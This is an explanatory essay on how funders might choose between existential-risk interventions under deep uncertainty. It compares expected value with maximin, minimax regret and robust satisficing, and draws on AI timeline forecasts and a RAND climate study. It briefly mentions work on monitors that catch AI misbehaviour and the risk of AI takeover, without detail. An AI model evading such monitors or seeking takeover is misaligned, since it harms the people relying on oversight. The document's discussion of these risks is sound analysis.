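# Robustness and the choice between existential risk interventions

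## Existential risk, ways to reduce it, and deep uncertainty

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The usual candidates are nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Governments, charities and researchers who want to lower these risks have to choose between interventions, which are any actions with that aim, such as funding a research programme, passing a law, pausing the development of a technology or stocking a refuge. They have poor information to guide them, because the effects that matter most may lie decades or millennia ahead. A common recommendation is to prefer robust interventions. Robustness, in its most general sense, is how well the case for an intervention holds up under changes in assumptions that are hard to settle. Whether the recommendation favours some interventions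 over others depends on which assumptions one varies and what kind of uncertainty surrounds them.

### Extinction and other permanent losses

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002 for outcomes that would annihilate intelligent life from Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* presents this definition alongside his later one, which limits the first half to premature extinction. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Greaves explains that the limit is needed because humanity will eventually die out anyway, if only with the heat death of the universe, and an extinction that came as late as physics allows would have no bearing on any decision.

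The second half of the definition covers futures in which people survive. The standard example is a lasting tyranny. A brutal regime that falls after ten years does not count as an existential catastrophe, however many people it kills, because humanity can recover from it. The same regime would count if it could hold power forever, for instance through surveillance that no opposition could escape. There is no settled answer to how much potential must be lost before the loss is existential, and the threshold of "most" is a convention.

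The distinction affects the choice of intervention. A refuge that keeps a few thousand people alive through a pandemic guards against extinction but does nothing to prevent tyranny. Worldwide surveillance of biological laboratories might lower the risk of extinction while making a permanent tyranny easier to establish.

### The main kinds of intervention

- Technical AI safety research looks for ways to keep AI systems under control, or to notice when they are not. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, is developing methods to measure how well automated monitors catch bad behaviour by AI systems, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025).
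- Regulation and pauses slow or constrain a dangerous technology. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants AI companies to halt work on their most advanced systems together and governments to follow with an international agreement; Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, make the case.
- Biosecurity aims to prevent or contain pandemics. Under nucleic acid screening, firms that make synthetic DNA check orders for sequences from dangerous pathogens. The United States now has a national policy on it, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, noted in late November 2026.
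- Refuges and food resilience help people live through a catastrophe that has already begun. Factories that grow edible protein from bacteria could go on producing if soot from a nuclear war blocked the sunlight that crops need.
- Knowledge and institutions put later decision-makers in a better position. In 2026 four METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside the AI company Anthropic to estimate how fast its models were improving, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Such access still depends on each company's goodwill.
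- Steering AI architectures means influencing which basic designs companies build. An architecture fixes how information flows through a system. A funder might back language models that write out their reasoning in readable text over designs that keep it in internal numbers.

### Comparing interventions by expected value

The standard way to compare such options is to choose the one with the highest expected value. An option's expected value is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results.

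Suppose a donor can fund one of two programmes and measures success by how much the programme lowers the probability of an existential catastrophe this century. (The figures here are invented.) A DNA screening programme has a 50% chance of lowering that probability by 20 in a million and otherwise does nothing. An AI safety project has a 30% chance of lowering it by 100 in a million, a 60% chance of doing nothing and a 10% chance of raising it by 100 in a million, perhaps because companies use its results to build stronger systems sooner. This last outcome is a backfire, meaning that an intervention raises the risk it was meant to lower or does greater harm elsewhere.

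Screening: 0.5 × 20 = 10 chances in a million

AI safety: (0.3 × 100) − (0.1 × 100) = 20 chances in a million

The AI project is expected to reduce risk twice as much as the other programme, but this depends on the probability of a backfire. If that probability is 20% and the chance of success is unchanged, the two programmes reduce risk equally on average. Above 30%, the AI project raises the risk on average, so the donor would do better to keep the money than to fund it.

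To convert chances per million into value, the donor also needs to know how bad a catastrophe would be. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney (2022) breaks the expected value of a lasting difference into four factors. Importance is how much better the good state (say, a surviving civilisation) is than the bad one at a given time. Tractability is how far an action can raise the probability of the good state. Persistence is how long the good state would last once secured, and complement persistence is how long the bad state would have lasted otherwise. Persistence alone can change the expected value greatly. If civilisation faces a constant 1% risk of destruction every year, it can expect to last about 100 years after a rescue. If the risk is 0.01%, it can expect to last about 10,000 years, which makes the rescue worth a hundred times more. Complement persistence distinguishes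 extinction, which is presumably permanent, from a tyranny that might collapse on its own after a century.

Estimates of the risk from asteroid impacts can draw on crater counts, but estimates of the risk from AI rest mostly on expert opinion. In December 2024, the research group AI Impacts asked authors at leading AI venues how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports a mean answer of 18% and a median of 10%, up from a median of 5% a year earlier. Only about one in ten of the people invited replied, and staff at the leading companies were probably under-represented. The question also combined extinction with survivable losses, so a donor cannot use the answers to work out how much a refuge is worth.

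Tractability is harder still to estimate, because it is the effect of the intervention on the risk, which means comparing the risk with and without it. AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions about what will happen. But about a year ago they did much worse on conditional questions ("if A happens, how likely is B?"), according to the Astral Codex Ten blog post *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. Even a good conditional forecast can mislead. If governments pause AI development only once the danger is obvious, worlds with a pause would look riskier than worlds without one, even if every pause helped.

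These problems get worse over longer time horizons. Studies that compare short and long forecasts consistently find that accuracy falls as the horizon lengthens, and Tarsney knows of no body of forecasts looking more than a century ahead that could be used to measure accuracy at that range. Still, on his models the case for trying to improve the far future often holds, though on some plausible assumptions it depends on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs.

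### From known probabilities to deep uncertainty

The donor's calculation needs a probability for every outcome. *Defining Uncertainty* (Walker, Harremoës and colleagues, 2003) gives a scale for how far our knowledge of a real problem falls short of that. The scale starts at determinism, the unattainable ideal of knowing everything precisely, and has four levels below it.

Statistical uncertainty is uncertainty that an analyst can describe adequately in statistical terms, such as measurement error. Expected value works as intended for this kind of uncertainty. Uncertainty about asteroid impacts is close to this kind, since astronomers can estimate how often asteroids of a given size hit the Earth.

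Under scenario uncertainty, an analyst can describe a range of outcomes but does not understand the mechanisms well enough to say how probable each one is. For example, an analyst can list several ways a nuclear war might start, and several amounts of soot it might put into the air, without being able to assign a frequency to any of them.

Recognised ignorance is a deeper form of uncertainty, in which the analyst knows neither how the parts of the system relate nor its statistical properties, and has only a weak scientific basis for writing scenarios. The behaviour of AI systems far more capable than any person arguably falls into this category. Walker and colleagues add that research can resolve some of this ignorance but not all of it, and that new knowledge sometimes increases uncertainty by revealing complications.

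In total ignorance, people are unaware that they do not know something. Nobody can give a current example, but past ones are easy to find. For instance, a planner in 1900 who listed the threats to civilisation would have left out nuclear weapons.

Deep uncertainty is a situation in which the evidence does not support a single probability for each outcome, or not all outcomes are known. It therefore includes scenario uncertainty and every level below it. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) suggest adding a level just above scenario uncertainty for cases where the evidence supports a range of probabilities but no single figure. Philosophers call such a belief an imprecise credence. If the donor can say only that the chance of a backfire is between 5% and 35%, the AI project's expected effect ranges from reducing the risk by 25 in a million to increasing it by 5 in a million. The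 screening programme's expected reduction of 10 in a million falls within that range, so comparing expected effects no longer shows which project is better.

Not everyone accepts that this can happen to a rational person. Tarsney assumes in his models that a rational agent assigns precise probabilities to everything that matters for a decision, so the donor should settle on a best guess, say 15%, and fund the AI project. Analysts who specialise in deep uncertainty reply that when evidence is this thin, the guess is close to arbitrary. Two sensible people could read the same evidence, settle on 10% and 30%, and fund different programmes. Choosing a number does allow the donor to decide, but the decision then depends more on the guess than on the evidence.

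Walker and colleagues borrow an earlier author's comparison of two expeditions. Captain Cook could chart his voyage round the world years in advance, but Lewis and Clark, crossing an unexplored continent, knew they would meet forks in the road without knowing where. Walker and colleagues conclude that travellers in Lewis and Clark's position need robust plans, which succeed in a variety of situations, or adaptive plans, which are easy to change on the way.

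### How far forecasts of advanced AI diverge

Current AI forecasts illustrate such a problem. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its AI timelines. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), published in June, reports forecasts of much slower progress from a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction).

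| Source | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would rather rely only on automated researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI | Likely in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI: better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
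| Forecasting Research Institute, polled April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that a commercial AI system beats 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | Median expert: 80% before 2100; if it happens, median year 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065 |

These dates refer to different milestones, so they do not directly contradict each other. A company could automate its own research years before an affordable product mastered every office job and most of a panel agreed that it had. Wording alone can shift such answers by decades. Portfolio notes that researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042, but a 50% chance of machines being able to take over every occupation only by 2098.

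Definitions probably do not account for the whole gap, though. Top-Expert-Dominating AI demands more skill than the panel's milestone, and the AI Futures Project gives it roughly even odds within 14 months. Multiplying the median expert's 80% by the 25% for 2039 gives only about a 20% chance of the panel's milestone in the next 13 years. (The product of two medians is a rough guide at best.)

Timing explains some of the rest. The panel answered months before METR reported in November that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. There were already signs that the panel expected too little. The median expert thought that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete software tasks that take people up to 3.4 hours, with 80% reliability. One model had reached 3.1 hours by early May.

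The faster forecast also has weak points. The speed-up surprised Lifland and colleagues, because less than three months earlier even the most aggressive version of their model had given it a probability below 4%. This is a reason to distrust the model's structure as well as its settings, and they have not reached a firm conclusion about what went wrong. In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had already noted that disagreements about the shape of one key trend lead to "vastly different predictions". Outsiders cannot properly check the new evidence because Anthropic withheld the most important parts of it, as Mother Jones reports. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI that it copes with much shorter tasks than these forecasts imply. His data cover messy everyday work, whereas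 METR's estimate rests on well-specified tests, so they could both be right about what they measure and the dispute would then be about which one predicts the future.

Asking more experts would not obviously help. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that in an earlier round of the same panel, disagreement between experts made up about half of the variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty made up the other half.

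The value of many interventions depends on when the decisive AI systems arrive. A research programme that needs ten years to produce results may be excellent if they arrive in 2050 but useless if they arrive in 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He rejects any plan that assumes more time than that, and any plan that would fail and has no fallback if events take longer.

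### What "is it robust?" can ask

His advice relies on one sense of robustness, but people who recommend robust interventions often mean another. The word can refer to three separate questions.

An intervention can be called robust if it does well across scenarios. Robust Decision Making, a method from the research organisation RAND, uses the word in this sense and tests policies against large numbers of simulated futures. A robust option performs reasonably well compared with its rivals in most of them, even if it is the best in none. Training more people to evaluate AI systems might qualify, since they would have work to do in 2027 and in 2050.

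An intervention's overall sign is insecure if it could plausibly do more harm than good. The donor's AI project has an insecure sign if its chance of backfiring could plausibly exceed 30%. The sign of any attempt to prevent extinction also depends on whether the future it preserves would be worth having. An intervention with a secure sign may still have little effect. For example, a small refuge on a remote island would rarely hurt anyone, but it might not save anyone either.

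There may be considerations nobody has thought of that would undermine the case for an intervention, a problem philosophers call unawareness. Testing the intervention against more scenarios helps only with scenarios that somebody has described. For example, most of the passenger forecasts for the Channel Tunnel ignored competition from low-cost airlines, and twenty years after it opened the tunnel still carried fewer people than forecasters had predicted. Rerunning those forecasts with many different assumptions about ferry prices would not have exposed the mistake.

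## Decision rules that reward robustness

A decision rule is a method for ranking options, given their possible results and whatever the decision-maker knows about probabilities. Maximising expected value is one rule. Several others need less information about probabilities, and people who recommend interventions that do well across many scenarios usually rely on one of them. The rules often rank the same options differently, so a funder's choice of rule can change which interventions it funds.

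### Four rules applied to one table

Suppose a foundation can afford only one of three programmes: safety research that works only on today's AI architecture, a campaign to slow AI development, or general resilience, such as food reserves and better hospitals. The table shows how many percentage points of existential risk each programme would remove in four scenarios, which the foundation considers equally likely. All the figures are invented. If AI would have come late anyway, the slowdown campaign increases risk, perhaps because careful companies lose ground to careless ones.

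| Programme | AI soon, today's architecture | AI soon, new architecture | AI late | Non-AI disaster | Expected value | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Research tied to today's architecture | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.75 | 0 | 3 |
| B. AI slowdown | 4 | 3 | −1 | 0 | 1.5 | −1 | 2 |
| C. General resilience | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.25 | 1 | 5 |

With equally likely scenarios, the expected value of a programme is the average of its four results. The research comes first with 1.75 points, but almost all of that comes from one scenario. If AI arrives soon on a new architecture, funding it achieves nothing.

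Maximin selects the option whose worst result is best. Resilience always removes at least 1 point, whereas the research may remove none and the slowdown may add one, so maximin favours resilience. The rule needs no probabilities, but it ignores everything except the worst result. If the research removed 60 points in the first scenario instead of 6, maximin would still favour resilience.

Minimax regret selects the option whose largest regret is smallest. Regret is how much worse an option does in a scenario than the best option for that scenario. If AI arrives soon on today's architecture, resilience removes 1 point where the research would have removed 6, so its regret is 5. Resilience, which wins under maximin, comes last under this rule. The slowdown comes first because it never falls more than 2 points behind the best programme, even though it is the only one that can backfire.

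Minimax regret can also favour splitting the money. If each programme's effect is proportional to its funding, giving 40% to the research, 40% to the slowdown and 20% to resilience reduces the largest regret to 1.8, lower than under any single programme. This mixture has an expected value of 1.55 points, less than funding the research alone, so a foundation that maximises expected value would still put everything into the research.

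Satisficing means seeking an outcome that is good enough by a set standard rather than the best one. Robust satisficing selects the option that meets the standard across the widest range of scenarios. If removing 1 point is good enough, resilience succeeds in all four scenarios and the other programmes in two each. If the foundation needs 3 points, the slowdown succeeds in two scenarios, the research in one and resilience in none. If it needs 5, only the research ever succeeds. The selection here therefore depends on the standard, and the rule provides no way to choose one.

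### When probabilities are known only within a range

The foundation may doubt that the scenarios are equally likely. Let *p* be the probability of the first scenario, AI soon on today's architecture, and let the other three share the remaining probability equally. The expected values are then:

Research: 6*p* + (1 − *p*)/3

Slowdown: 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*)/3

Resilience: *p* + 4(1 − *p*)/3

The research has the highest expected value when *p* is above 1/6, and resilience does when *p* is below it. The slowdown is never the best, although at 1/6 it trails the other two by only about 0.06 points. A foundation that is sure *p* lies between 20% and 40% does not need a more exact figure, because the research is best throughout that range. The choice is harder if the evidence supports only an imprecise credence from 10% to 40%.

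| Programme | Expected value at *p* = 0.1 | Expected value at *p* = 0.4 | Lowest in the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Research tied to today's architecture | 0.9 | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| B. AI slowdown | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| C. General resilience | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Worst-case expectation takes each option's lowest expected value in the range and selects the option for which it is highest, which here is resilience. The rule is pessimistic about the probabilities, but unlike maximin it still averages over scenarios, so a very unlikely disaster can count for little.

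Maximality is much more permissive. It rules out an option only if a single other option has a higher expected value at every probability in the range. Resilience is the best of the three options at 0.1 and the worst at 0.4, while the research beats the slowdown at 0.4 but loses to it at 0.1, so maximality permits all three. A related rule, which philosophers call Liberal, permits only options that are best at some probability in the range. It would exclude the slowdown, but the foundation would still have to choose between the research and resilience on other grounds.

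Mogensen and Thorstad argue that none of these rules for imprecise credences gives enough weight to robustness. They picture a committee in which each member holds one of the probabilities that the evidence allows. Under Liberal, an option is permissible if a single member supports it, no matter how many others think it would be a disaster. Worst-case expectation judges each option by the member who thinks least of it. Two tax policies might do equally well under the most optimistic assumptions and equally badly under the most pessimistic, while one does much better in between. That policy seems more robust, but worst-case expectation ranks the two equally. A rule that rewards robustness should apparently consider how much of the committee supports each option.

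### Robust Decision Making in a climate study

RAND's Robust Decision Making applies this idea to policy problems. Analysts simulate futures to find the conditions in which each plan fails, then compare or improve the plans. RAND researchers who use the method often recommend robust satisficing, but they also say they aim to show decision-makers the main trade-offs and leave the choice to them.

In an early example, Robalino and Lempert (2000), in *Carrots and sticks for new technology*, asked when a government trying to reduce greenhouse gas emissions should add technology subsidies to a carbon tax. A carbon tax makes polluting technologies more expensive for everyone, while a subsidy makes clean technologies cheaper for people willing to try them. But subsidies cost money and may support technologies that nobody wants.

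They began by simulating a world economy of many producers, each choosing between energy technologies with high, medium or low emissions. The producers differ in how they weigh cost against performance, and they learn about a new technology by asking others who have used it. A technology may also become cheaper as more producers adopt it. Early adopters can therefore benefit everyone else, which is the main economic argument for subsidising them.

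The next step was to define three strategies. The first was a carbon tax that starts at $100 per ton and rises by 5% a year. The second was a subsidy that covers 40% of the cost of low-emission technology, and the third combined the two. Each strategy adapts to events. The tax returns to its starting level if the world economy stops growing. The subsidy ends once low-emission technologies have half the market, or after 15 years if they have not reached a fifth.

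The model has more than 40 parameters, including the damage from climate change and the speed at which producers learn. Robalino and Lempert thought the evidence was too poor to give each parameter a probability distribution, so they searched for combinations of values that agree with known facts. Each combination had to reproduce the energy market and emissions of 1995, and no new technology could go from 1% to 50% of the market in less than 20 years. The search produced 1,611 combinations. Projected over the following century, they gave annual emissions anywhere from 1 billion to more than 30 billion tons of carbon.

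Nobody could interpret results that varied along so many dimensions. Robalino and Lempert therefore used statistical tests to find the four parameters that most affected the spread of clean technology, and added climate damage as a fifth. They ran the strategies on a grid of values for these five parameters while holding the others at their averages. At each point on the grid they calculated each strategy's regret, measured as how far its total economic output from 1995 to 2045 fell short of the best strategy's.

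The tax alone did best when producers had similar preferences, learned little from each other and gained little from wider use of a technology. When these effects were more than negligible, the combined strategy generally had less regret. The subsidy alone was never a good response to climate change.

To turn this into advice, Robalino and Lempert calculated a threshold instead of estimating how likely the benefits of early adoption were to be important. The combined strategy comes out ahead if that probability is above roughly one in three (odds of about 1 to 2). People who disagree about the exact probability can still agree on a policy if all their estimates are above the threshold, just as the foundation can agree on the research if everyone puts *p* above 1/6.

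A final search for counterexamples, through about 5,000 further combinations of parameters, found some in which the tax alone did better, for example when producers learned nothing from each other or when energy costs had no effect on growth. For some other combinations, chance made the results vary so much that they did not show which strategy was better.

The study shows that the combined strategy holds up well when the model's parameters change, but not that the model has the right structure. Robalino and Lempert say that their producers, who ask others at random, are almost certainly a poor picture of real economic networks, and changing the parameters does not test that assumption. A similar model of existential risk would be harder to check against evidence. The climate study could reject combinations of parameters that failed to match the energy market of 1995, but humanity has never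 gone extinct, so there is no past case to compare with the model's results.

The method itself also lacks a long track record. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that the decisions it is meant to improve will play out over decades or longer, so nobody can yet compare its results with those of other methods. Existing evaluations cover how people use the tools and what they think of them. The case for robust satisficing as a rule for long-term choices therefore has to rest mainly on argument.

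Whichever decision rule is used, the method has the advantage that finding a plan's weak point can lead to a better plan. In the foundation's table, the research fails if AI arrives soon on a new architecture. If the researchers could redesign the project so that some of its results carried over, and its four figures became 5, 2, 1 and 0, its expected value would rise from 1.75 to 2 and its largest regret would fall from 3 to 2. A foundation that only ranked the three original programmes would miss this option.

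### Whether robustness measures hide probabilities

Advocates of robust satisficing object to relying on a best guess because the option that looks best on that guess may do badly on most of the other probabilities that fit the evidence. Mogensen and Thorstad ask what "most" means. Any answer needs a way to measure the size of a set of probabilities, and measuring that looks a lot like assigning probabilities to them.

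The research has the highest expected value whenever *p* is above 1/6, which covers 78% of the foundation's range from 0.1 to 0.4. The domain criterion, an older rule that inspired RAND's approach, would therefore select the research. But this rule gives equal weight to equal lengths of the range, which looks just like believing that *p* is equally likely to lie anywhere in it. In that case the foundation has a precise probability after all, the average of 0.25. At that value all four scenarios are equally likely, so the first table applies and the foundation has no reason to reject ordinary expected value. The statistician Leonard Savage made the general point that uncertainty about a probability reduces to a single figure if it is itself expressed in probabilities.

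Mogensen and Thorstad suggest the reply that the measure would be a probability only if exactly one value of *p* were correct and the foundation did not know which. Many philosophers who defend imprecise credences deny that a single value is correct. They hold that when evidence is incomplete, even an ideally rational person would have an imprecise belief, so the correct response is the whole range. The 78% would then resemble a share of the committee's votes rather than the chance that the research is the best option.

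This reply has limits, as Mogensen and Thorstad acknowledge. Specialists in deep uncertainty often describe probabilities as unknown, which suggests there is a correct value to know. The reply also fails when analysts count scenarios, as they usually do in Robust Decision Making, because exactly one scenario will come true. Choosing the option that is good enough in the most scenarios is mathematically the same as giving every scenario equal probability, scoring each result 1 if it is good enough and 0 if not, and maximising the expected score.

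Even the way an analyst divides up the future can then change the decision. Suppose the foundation considers 2 points good enough. The slowdown succeeds in two scenarios, and research and resilience succeed in one each. Now suppose an analyst splits "non-AI disaster" into three scenarios, a pandemic, a nuclear war and a volcanic winter, and each programme scores the same in all three as it did before. Resilience now succeeds in three of the six scenarios and the slowdown still in only two, so the foundation would switch to resilience although nobody has learned anything about the world.

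The problem disappears when one option meets the standard in every scenario. If the standard is 1 point, resilience always meets it, and no weighting of the scenarios could put another programme ahead. This kind of robustness doesn't depend on hidden probabilities, but someone still has to choose the standard and the list of scenarios. In most other cases, analysts who count scenarios should state their weights and check whether different ones would change the answer.

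### Why settle for good enough?

One can defend robustness without satisficing. The domain criterion also rewards robustness, but it counts the cases in which an option is best, while robust satisficing counts the cases in which it is good enough. Mogensen and Thorstad ask what justifies the lower standard.

The most familiar defence of satisficing comes from Herbert Simon, who studied how people with limited time and knowledge make decisions. Someone selling a house might set a minimum price and accept the first offer that reaches it, because waiting for the best possible offer would take too long. This does not explain why a funder who already knows all the options should prefer a good enough one. The philosopher Michael Slote goes further, holding that it can be rational to take a good enough option even when a better one is just as easy to get. Many people find that hard to accept, and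 Mogensen and Thorstad avoid relying on it by treating robust satisficing as a first filter. If several options pass equally well, the decision-maker can choose between them on other grounds, for instance by rejecting any option that another beats in every respect.

Their own defence compares the two rules to voting systems. Under the domain criterion, each member of the imaginary committee votes only for the option with the highest expected value by that member's probabilities, as in plurality voting, the system most democracies use. Under robust satisficing, each member votes for every option that is good enough, as in approval voting.

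Plurality voting can split support between similar options. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a mixture of carbon taxes and subsidies, and 40% prefer taxes alone. The mixture wins if it appears on the ballot once. If the ballot lists two versions of it with different subsidies, each may get 30% and lose to taxes alone, even though most voters prefer a mixture. Under approval voting, voters can support both versions, so a mixture can still win.

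Funders could easily run into this problem, because the way they divide a programme into separate options is largely arbitrary. The research is best across 78% of the foundation's range and resilience across 22%. If four teams offered slightly different versions of the research, and each were best on an equal share of the 78%, each version would have about 20%. The domain criterion would then select resilience, merely because there were several good research proposals.

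The defence requires that adding a new option not change which of the old options count as good enough. RAND's usual practice does not meet this condition, because it judges options by regret, which compares each one with the best available. A fixed standard, such as removing 1 point of risk, would meet it.

Minimax regret has the same weakness. Suppose someone offers the foundation a fourth programme, a slow research project that removes 3 points if AI comes late and nothing in the other scenarios. It has the lowest expected value of the four and would rank last under minimax regret. But adding it raises the slowdown's regret in the late-AI scenario from 2 to 4. The largest regret of the original research is still 3, so the foundation would now switch from the slowdown to the original research because of a project it would not fund.

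RAND researchers defend regret by arguing that decision-makers do not want their choices to look foolish in hindsight. Mogensen and Thorstad give this less weight than the danger of irrelevant options changing the result. They also argue that regret is a poor measure of catastrophe. If a runaway greenhouse effect made the Earth uninhabitable and nothing could have prevented it, regret would be zero despite the catastrophe.

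The comparison with voting gives satisficing only limited support. It shows that approval voting has an advantage over plurality voting, but there are many other voting systems, including some that use full rankings and need no standard of what is good enough. Mogensen and Thorstad consider this the strongest obstacle to their defence. The foundation's table suggests that choosing the standard is another obstacle. A fixed standard protects the decision from irrelevant options, but the choice moves from resilience to the slowdown to the research as the standard rises from 1 to 3 to 5. Some problems have a natural standard, such as the height of flood that a town's defences must withstand, but it is much less clear what reduction in existential risk would count as enough.

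### Keeping expected value and distrusting the estimates

People who favour expected value can keep the rule while accepting that estimates of long-term effects are fragile. The philosopher John Broome, whom Mogensen and Thorstad discuss, takes this position on climate policy. He agrees that the evidence does not determine every probability, but advises governments to keep expected value theory and "do your best with probabilities and values". On this view, the weakness of an estimate is a reason to treat it cautiously and look for better evidence.

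Caution about an estimate can change a decision even when the decision rule stays the same. When a funder compares several uncertain programmes, the one with the highest estimate is quite likely to be overestimated. A sensible analyst therefore reduces figures that rest on weak evidence. If the 6 points for the research were little more than a guess and the other figures were well supported, the analyst might cut the 6 to 4. The expected value of the research would then fall to 1.25, and the slowdown would rank first with 1.5.

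The foundation can also use expected value to calculate what a study would be worth before it chooses. Suppose it thinks *p* is either 0.1 or 0.4, with an even chance of each. The average is 0.25, so without further information it should fund the research on today's architecture and expect to remove 1.75 points. If a study could reveal the true value first, the foundation would choose resilience at 0.1 and expect to remove 1.3 points, or choose the research at 0.4 and expect to remove 2.6. The average is 1.95, compared with 1.75 without the study. The study is therefore worth up to 0.2 points, and the foundation should commission it if its cost and delay would lose less than that.

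Some critics of expected value calculations object to them in practice rather than in principle. The online essay *How to think about an uncertain future* distinguishes between maximising expected value as an aim and using a calculation to pursue it, and criticises the calculation. It argues that exact figures can give a false impression of precision, lead funders to invest too heavily in one option and distract them from risks they have not thought of. It gives the example of banks, which since the 2008 financial crisis have put less effort into estimating how likely each risk is and more into finding out how badly it would hurt them. The author admits to being no historian, and banks get feedback on their risk management far more often than funders of extinction prevention do. But the distinction between aim and method is useful, because someone can use scenarios and stress tests to make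 better decisions while still regarding expected value as the correct standard.

The expected-value reply works best when there is time to learn. If the foundation must decide before anyone can improve the estimate, then under that reply it should act on its best guess of 0.25 and fund the research. The calculation of the study's value also assumed that *p* was equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.4. A critic who thinks the evidence supports only a range will say that those even odds are another invented number.

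Robust rules also have drawbacks, as the same range shows. The foundation gives up 1.4 points of expected risk reduction if it chooses resilience and *p* is really 0.4, but only 0.4 points if it chooses the research and *p* is really 0.1. Anyone who prefers resilience because its worst expectation is higher should be able to explain why avoiding the smaller loss matters more than avoiding the larger one.

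### Caution about the world and about one's own difference

Whether resilience is the cautious choice depends on whether the foundation is being cautious about the difference it makes or about how much risk is left. The first table lists only the difference it makes, which is the risk that each programme removes. Suppose that without any programme the risk would be 20% in the first scenario, 10% in the second and 5% in each of the others (invented figures again). The first scenario is then the most dangerous whichever programme the foundation funds, with a remaining risk of 14% under the research, 16% under the slowdown and 19% under resilience.

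When maximin is applied to the remaining risk, it favours the research and ranks resilience last. Worst-case expectation also switches to the research. Expected value, minimax regret and maximality give the same answers as before, because they depend only on the differences between programmes, which have not changed. Maximin favoured resilience in the first table because resilience guarantees the foundation some success, even though another programme does more to reduce the danger in the worst scenario.

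Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, call an aversion to risk in one's own impact "difference-making risk aversion". Their example is Evie, who has $1,000 to give away. She believes preventing extinction has the highest expected value, but the chance that her money will decide whether humanity survives is perhaps one in a trillion trillion. A health charity would almost certainly do some good. If Evie wants to be confident that she personally achieves something, she should choose the health charity.

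Greaves made the same point in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, adding that people usually mean something else by risk aversion. Ordinary risk aversion concerns how things turn out overall. Someone who is risk-averse in that sense worries about the world ending badly, and so might have more reason than others to work on preventing extinction. Greaves and colleagues caution that this kind of risk aversion can either increase or reduce that reason.

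They offer two arguments that difference-making risk aversion conflicts with wanting the world to go well. The first uses a fair coin. If a donor does nothing, the world will have a value of 10 on heads and 0 on tails. A safe gift adds 10 in either case, giving the world an even chance of a value of 10 or 20. A risky gift adds nothing on heads but 21 on tails, giving the world an even chance of 10 or 21. The risky gift is clearly better for the world, but a donor sufficiently averse to achieving nothing will choose the safe one.

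The second argument involves two donors, Rio and Renzo. Each can choose a safe project that saves two lives but does a little harm, or a risky one that saves either four lives or none. If both choose risky projects, exactly one will succeed, so together they are certain to save four lives and do no harm. But if each donor dislikes the risk of saving nobody, both may choose safe projects, which together save the same four lives but also do harm. A large community of funders could make this mistake on a bigger scale if each funder insisted on a reliable success of its own.

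A similar problem arises with ambiguity aversion, a preference for options whose probabilities are well established. Some donors prefer health charities to extinction prevention because trials have measured the charities' effects, while the effects of extinction prevention are largely guesswork. Greaves and colleagues reply that the size of the extinction risk is already extremely uncertain, and that there is no particular reason to think trying to reduce it makes the world's prospects any more ambiguous. A donor who chooses the health charity avoids only ambiguity about their own contribution.

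These arguments do not show that wanting a reliable impact is wrong. Greaves and colleagues allow that people may want it because it makes their own lives more meaningful, and they do not consider the argument from cases like Rio and Renzo completely conclusive. *Better difference-making views*, a later reply, proposes ways to care about one's own difference without these problems. One is to stop measuring every option against inaction. Another is to compare the overall spread of results under each option without matching them up state by state, so that it no longer matters whether a gift does its good on heads or on tails.

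## Whether a lower extinction risk reliably makes the future better

The foundation's tables counted every point of existential risk removed as a gain. For extinction risk, this takes for granted that the world is better off when the risk falls, which is a different matter from whether a programme makes it fall. In November 2025 DiGiovanni, in *Outcome robustness and implementation robustness*, gave each half of the problem a name, crediting the framework to Anni Leskelä. An intervention has outcome robustness if moving its target variable in the intended direction would be good overall. It has implementation robustness if it would move that variable as intended, without side effects that outweigh the benefit. The two can combine in four ways:

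- Both hold. The intervention lowers the risk of extinction, the lower risk makes the future better, and nothing else of importance changes.
- The target is wrong. The intervention lowers the risk, but survival leads to something worse than extinction would have.
- The target moves the wrong way. AI safety research might make companies complacent, for example, and so raise the risk of an AI takeover.
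- Something else gets worse. The same research might prevent a takeover but make a war between great powers with new weapons more likely.

DiGiovanni, who gives the last two examples, warns that people who have checked one kind of robustness easily forget the other. To test outcome robustness alone, suppose an intervention lowers the probability of extinction and has no side effects. It makes the future better only if the futures in which humanity survives are better, on average, than whatever would follow extinction.

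### The standard argument

The usual case for preventing extinction assumes that the future could be vast, that it is good in expectation, and that surviving the present dangers secures it.

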